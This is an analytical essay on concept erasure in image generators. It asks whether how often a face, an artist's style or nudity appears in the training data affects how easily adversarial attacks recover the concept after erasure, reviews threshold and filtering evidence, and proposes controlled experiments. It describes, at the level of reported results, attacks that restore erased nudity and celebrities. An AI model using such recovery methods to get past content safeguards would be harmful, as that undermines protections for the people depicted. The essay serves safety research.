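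Other studies of unlearning measure memorisation instead. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports that image classifiers typically have more trouble unlearning highly memorised examples. In language models, *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) found only a weak correlation between memorisation and difficulty for examples that appeared once, and a stronger one for examples repeated in the training data. But a model can memorise an odd picture it rarely saw, and it can learn what cats look like without memorising any particular cat. These findings are also about individual examples, some of them repeated, whereas a painter's style or a kind of animal appears in many different images.

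### Imitation thresholds

For image generators, the best evidence on the effect of concept frequency is about how models learn a concept. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images a model needs before it can imitate a face or a style. They compared different concepts within one trained model. Training a generator repeatedly with different numbers of images of one concept would be more direct, but they estimate that this would cost about $10 million for a concept with 100,000 images.

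The researchers collected 400 names in each of four groups and estimated how many training images showed each person's face or each artist's work. They then generated 1,000 images per name and used recognition models to score how closely these resembled the training images. They sorted the names by frequency and used a change-detection algorithm to find where the scores first jumped. The table gives the number of training images at that point.

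| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The method assumes that common and rare names differ in nothing else that affects imitation, and that every image of a concept contributes equally to what the model learns. Verma and colleagues give reasons to doubt the second assumption. Celebrities seem to need more images than politicians because fewer of their photographs show them alone. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images, nearly twice the celebrity threshold, but the model imitates her poorly, perhaps because she is alone in only six of them. The estimates still agreed fairly well with people's judgements. Fifteen participants rated generated faces, and 82.5% of the time their ratings matched whether the celebrity was above or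 below the threshold.

Erasure experiments use concepts far above these thresholds. Verma and colleagues count about 213,000 training images for Van Gogh, more than a thousand times what the model seems to need to learn a painter's style. Brad Pitt and Taylor Swift are presumably well above the threshold for faces. This is hard to avoid, because nobody can test the erasure of something the model never drew, but existing experiments therefore hardly cover the range in which frequency matters most for learning.

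Concepts that are easier to learn also don't seem to return more easily after erasure. The model needed fewer images to learn a style than a face, yet optimised prompts recovered celebrities from ESD's models far more often than Van Gogh's style.

Comparisons between concepts of the same type also do not support the idea that concepts seen more often are harder to erase. Van Gogh must be among the most reproduced painters in the training data, but his style was among the easiest to remove in HUB. Elon Musk is presumably photographed more than the singer Adam Lambert, yet text-free inversion recovered Lambert from STEREO's models more often. These few examples can't rule out an effect of frequency, but if there is one, other differences between concepts easily hide it.

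Frequency could also produce a misleading correlation. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao and colleagues, 2024), which Verma and colleagues cite, found that models that handle both images and text perform better on concepts that were more frequent in their training data, and that steady gains in performance require exponentially more examples. A generator may therefore draw a common painter's style more reliably than a rare painter's, both before erasure and under attack. Raw success rates would then make the common style look more recoverable, an effect that normalised recovery corrects for.

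### Concepts missing from the training data

Pham and colleagues provide the only evidence connecting training data to one of the attacks. It comes from two controls that used unerased models and concepts those models had not learned.

In one control, they fitted embeddings to four film characters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had searched LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned images, for pictures resembling each character. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times, often as duplicates, while Gwen Stacy appeared rarely and Spiderman 2099 not at all. The fitted embeddings worked much better for Sonic and Miles Morales than for the other two.

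The other control used two small diffusion models trained on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one on every digit except zero. An embedding fitted to pictures of zeros worked worse on the model trained without zeros. This experiment is cleaner than the one with film characters because the two models differed only in their training data. The film characters also differ in costume and drawing style, and some may be harder to capture in one vector.

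Pham and colleagues show the results of both controls only as sample pictures, without scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. The controls also compare plenty of examples with few or none, so they can't show whether a concept with a million images returns more readily than one with ten thousand. Someone could easily test this with the digit experiment by training a series of models on different numbers of images of zeros, erasing the zero from each model and then attacking them.

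### Explicit images and filtered training data

Models trained on filtered data offer a rough natural experiment on how a concept's frequency in training affects its recoverability. Investigations by Birhane and colleagues in 2021 and Thiel in 2023, both cited by Verma and colleagues, found explicit images in the LAION collections. Pham and colleagues add that many offensive images in LAION-400M, an earlier collection, had survived the standard filters.

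The number of explicit images in a collection like LAION-5B is hard to estimate because the software that counts them misclassifies some images. The English part of LAION-5B has 2.3 billion images, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images would report about 23 million explicit ones even if there were none.

The size of the collection also limits what a filter can achieve. Suppose 1% of those 2.3 billion images showed nudity and a filter caught 99.9% of them. About 23,000 would remain, more than sixty times the number that Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed to imitate a celebrity. Nobody has estimated a threshold for nudity, which may need more images than a single face because it takes more forms. Still, it is not surprising that filtering only about halved the number of images with exposed body parts between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

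If concepts that appear more often in the training data were more recoverable, filtering should make nudity less recoverable relative to concepts the filter left alone. The AEGIS tests allow a rough check because they included attacks on nudity, Van Gogh's style and the church in both version 1.4 and the filtered version 2.1. The table shows the change in UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate between the two versions, in percentage points.

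| Erasure method | Nudity | Average of Van Gogh and church | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | +1 | +16 | −15 |
| AdvUnlearn | −7 | −2 | −5 |
| AEGIS | +19 | +13 | +6 |

Nudity became relatively less recoverable under ESD and AdvUnlearn, as the frequency explanation predicts, but relatively more recoverable under AEGIS. With 50 to 142 prompts per concept, only the ESD difference is large enough to suggest a real effect, and even that could be due to chance.

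The new text encoder is another possible cause. Verma and colleagues found that version 2.1 needed more images than version 1.5 to imitate every group they tested, from 22% more for modern artists to 65% more for classical ones. They attribute this difference to the encoder.

The evidence from Stable Diffusion 3 is equally ambiguous. In the CeFlune tests, the unmodified model produced nudity less reliably than any of the other five concepts, which might suggest that its training data contained little nudity. But it was almost as unreliable on the tench, a fish, even though developers don't filter fish out of training data. Nudity also wasn't the easiest concept to remove from this model.

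Filtering nudity out of the training data could also test whether models use the same features to draw nude and clothed bodies. If they do, a model trained on few nudes should draw clothed people worse, with more errors in limbs and posture. Comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0 can't settle this because the text encoder changed along with the data. The test would need two models that differ only in whether their training images were filtered.

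### Why captions undercount nudity and style

The easiest way to count how often a concept appears is to search the captions for its name. This works badly when people have no reason to mention what a picture shows. Verma and colleagues note that it would fail for shoes and trees. Nudity often has the same problem, because the caption of a nude painting may give only the title and artist, and the caption of a beach photograph may mention only the beach. Styles also appear in images whose captions don't name them, such as pictures of posters, phone cases and the work of imitators.

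Verma and colleagues checked how often captions fail to name celebrities shown in the images. They ran a face recogniser on 100,000 random images from LAION's English collection to look for ten famous people. It found 120 matches, but only six of those images had captions that named the person. Abraham Lincoln accounted for 52 of the matches, and only one of those captions named him. The other 51 images are 98% of his matches, and scaling up to the whole collection gives 1.17 million such images. But Verma and colleagues consider the error small because the 51 images are only 0.051% of the sample.

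Some of those matches are probably mistakes. The recogniser found more than three times as many matches for Lincoln as for Donald Trump, which seems unlikely for images collected from the internet. About 57,000 of the sampled images contained faces, so a false-match rate of 0.1% would be enough to account for every Lincoln match. The true undercount could therefore be much smaller than 98%. A person could check the 120 images by eye in an afternoon.

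Caption counts can also be too high, since on average only 60% of the images whose captions named a concept showed it. Aliases cause larger errors. A search for "Thandiwe Newton" found 172 images of the actor, well below the celebrity threshold, although the model imitated her well. A search using the earlier spelling, "Thandie", found 12,177 more. The count for the artist Gustav Adolf Mossa rose from 19 images to nearly 16,000 when the search included his surname alone.

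No one has tested this, but the number of training images whose captions name a concept might predict recovery through typed prompts, while the total number of images showing it might predict recovery through text-free inversion. An image whose caption names Van Gogh can teach the model to connect his name with his style, while an unlabelled image can teach it only how such pictures look. If the hypothesis is right, a caption count would underestimate how easily inversion recovers nudity.

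### How breadth and frequency get mixed up

A short calculation shows how an effect of breadth can look like an effect of frequency. Let $N$ be the number of training images of a concept, $k$ the number of distinct forms it takes and $m$ the average number of images per form. Then $N = km$, and

$$\log N = \log k + \log m$$

Suppose that normalised recovery depends on both parts:

$$R = a + b \log k + c \log m$$

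Here $b$ is the effect of breadth and $c$ is the effect of seeing each form more often. A researcher who has only the total $N$ will fit a single slope. If $k$ and $m$ vary independently across concepts, that slope is

$$\frac{b V_k + c V_m}{V_k + V_m}$$

where $V_k$ and $V_m$ are the variances of $\log k$ and $\log m$. The slope is positive even when $c$ is zero. For example, if each tenfold increase in forms raised recovery by 0.2, images per form had no effect and the two variances were equal, recovery would appear to rise by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in training images. A correlation between training counts and recovery would therefore not show that repetition makes a concept harder to erase.

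The variety in a concept's training images can also differ from the variety in what the model generates. Verma and colleagues give the example of Samuel L. Jackson, whose training photographs show him at different ages, with and without hair and a beard. The model almost always generates him as a bald, middle-aged man with little or no beard. A researcher should therefore measure $k$ from the original model's outputs as well as from its training images.

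Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured entanglement, or how much an object overlaps with related objects in the activity of one cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their coefficient, $\hat{\kappa}$, is the share of the target's samples that lie close to a sample from some neighbouring concept. It was 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.77 for cats, but 0.27 for castles. The coefficient barely depends on how many neighbours they include. For horses, it was 0.78 with mares alone, rose to 0.81 with ponies added, and stayed there with five more neighbours.

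The overlap between a concept and its neighbours affects what else an eraser removes. After STEREO erased castles, the model scored 32 out of 100 for how well it still generated neighbouring concepts. After STEREO erased dogs, the score was under 2. A gentler eraser would spare the neighbouring concepts but might leave more of the dog concept in the model. Dogs are common, varied and highly entangled with other concepts, and any of these could explain why Fuchi and Takagi found them hard to erase.

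### Matched pairs within one type

Comparing concepts of the same type would separate frequency from breadth. Faces suit this best because each belongs to one person with one main name. A researcher could pair two actors of similar age and appearance, one with about 2,000 training images and the other with about 200,000. Both numbers are well above the threshold for celebrities, so the original model should draw both people. The pair should also match in the share of photographs that show the person alone and in how much the generated faces vary. If $k$ is the same for both actors, the expected difference in recovery is simply

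$$R_1 - R_2 = c\,(\log N_1 - \log N_2)$$

The researcher would erase two faces with the same method and settings, then try to recover both with optimised prompts, learned embeddings and text-free inversion. The counts of each face's training images should cover aliases and include an estimate of uncaptioned images, and the comparison should use normalised recovery.

We could learn very little from one pair. Inversion recovered Swift, Lambert and Musk from STEREO's models in 94%, 64% and 46% of cases, a standard deviation of about 24 points. If celebrities in general vary that much, estimating the average difference to within 10 points would take about 45 pairs. Three people are a poor basis for this estimate, and good matching should reduce the number of pairs needed. The experiment is still feasible, because Verma and colleagues have already estimated counts for 400 celebrities and UCE can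 erase a name quickly.

Objects would allow the opposite comparison, with frequency held constant and breadth varied. A researcher could compare two objects with similar image counts and similar $\hat{\kappa}$, one that nearly always looks the same and one that takes many forms. UnlearnCanvas can't show the effect of changing frequency because its images are balanced across styles and objects.

Nudity has no obvious concept to pair it with, so studying it would need a different experiment, in which the researcher controls the training data. Small models could again serve as a first step. To vary frequency, the researcher could train one series of models on different numbers of handwritten zeros, all from the same few writers. A second series could keep the number of zeros fixed and increase the number of writers, which would vary breadth. A larger version could do the same with pictures of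 people.

The researcher should include the test concept from the start of training. Adding it to a finished model by fine-tuning would take less compute but could give the wrong answer. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that language models that also process images forget fine-tuned knowledge much faster than knowledge from their original training. If image generators behave similarly, a concept added late would seem easy to erase no matter how often the model had seen it.
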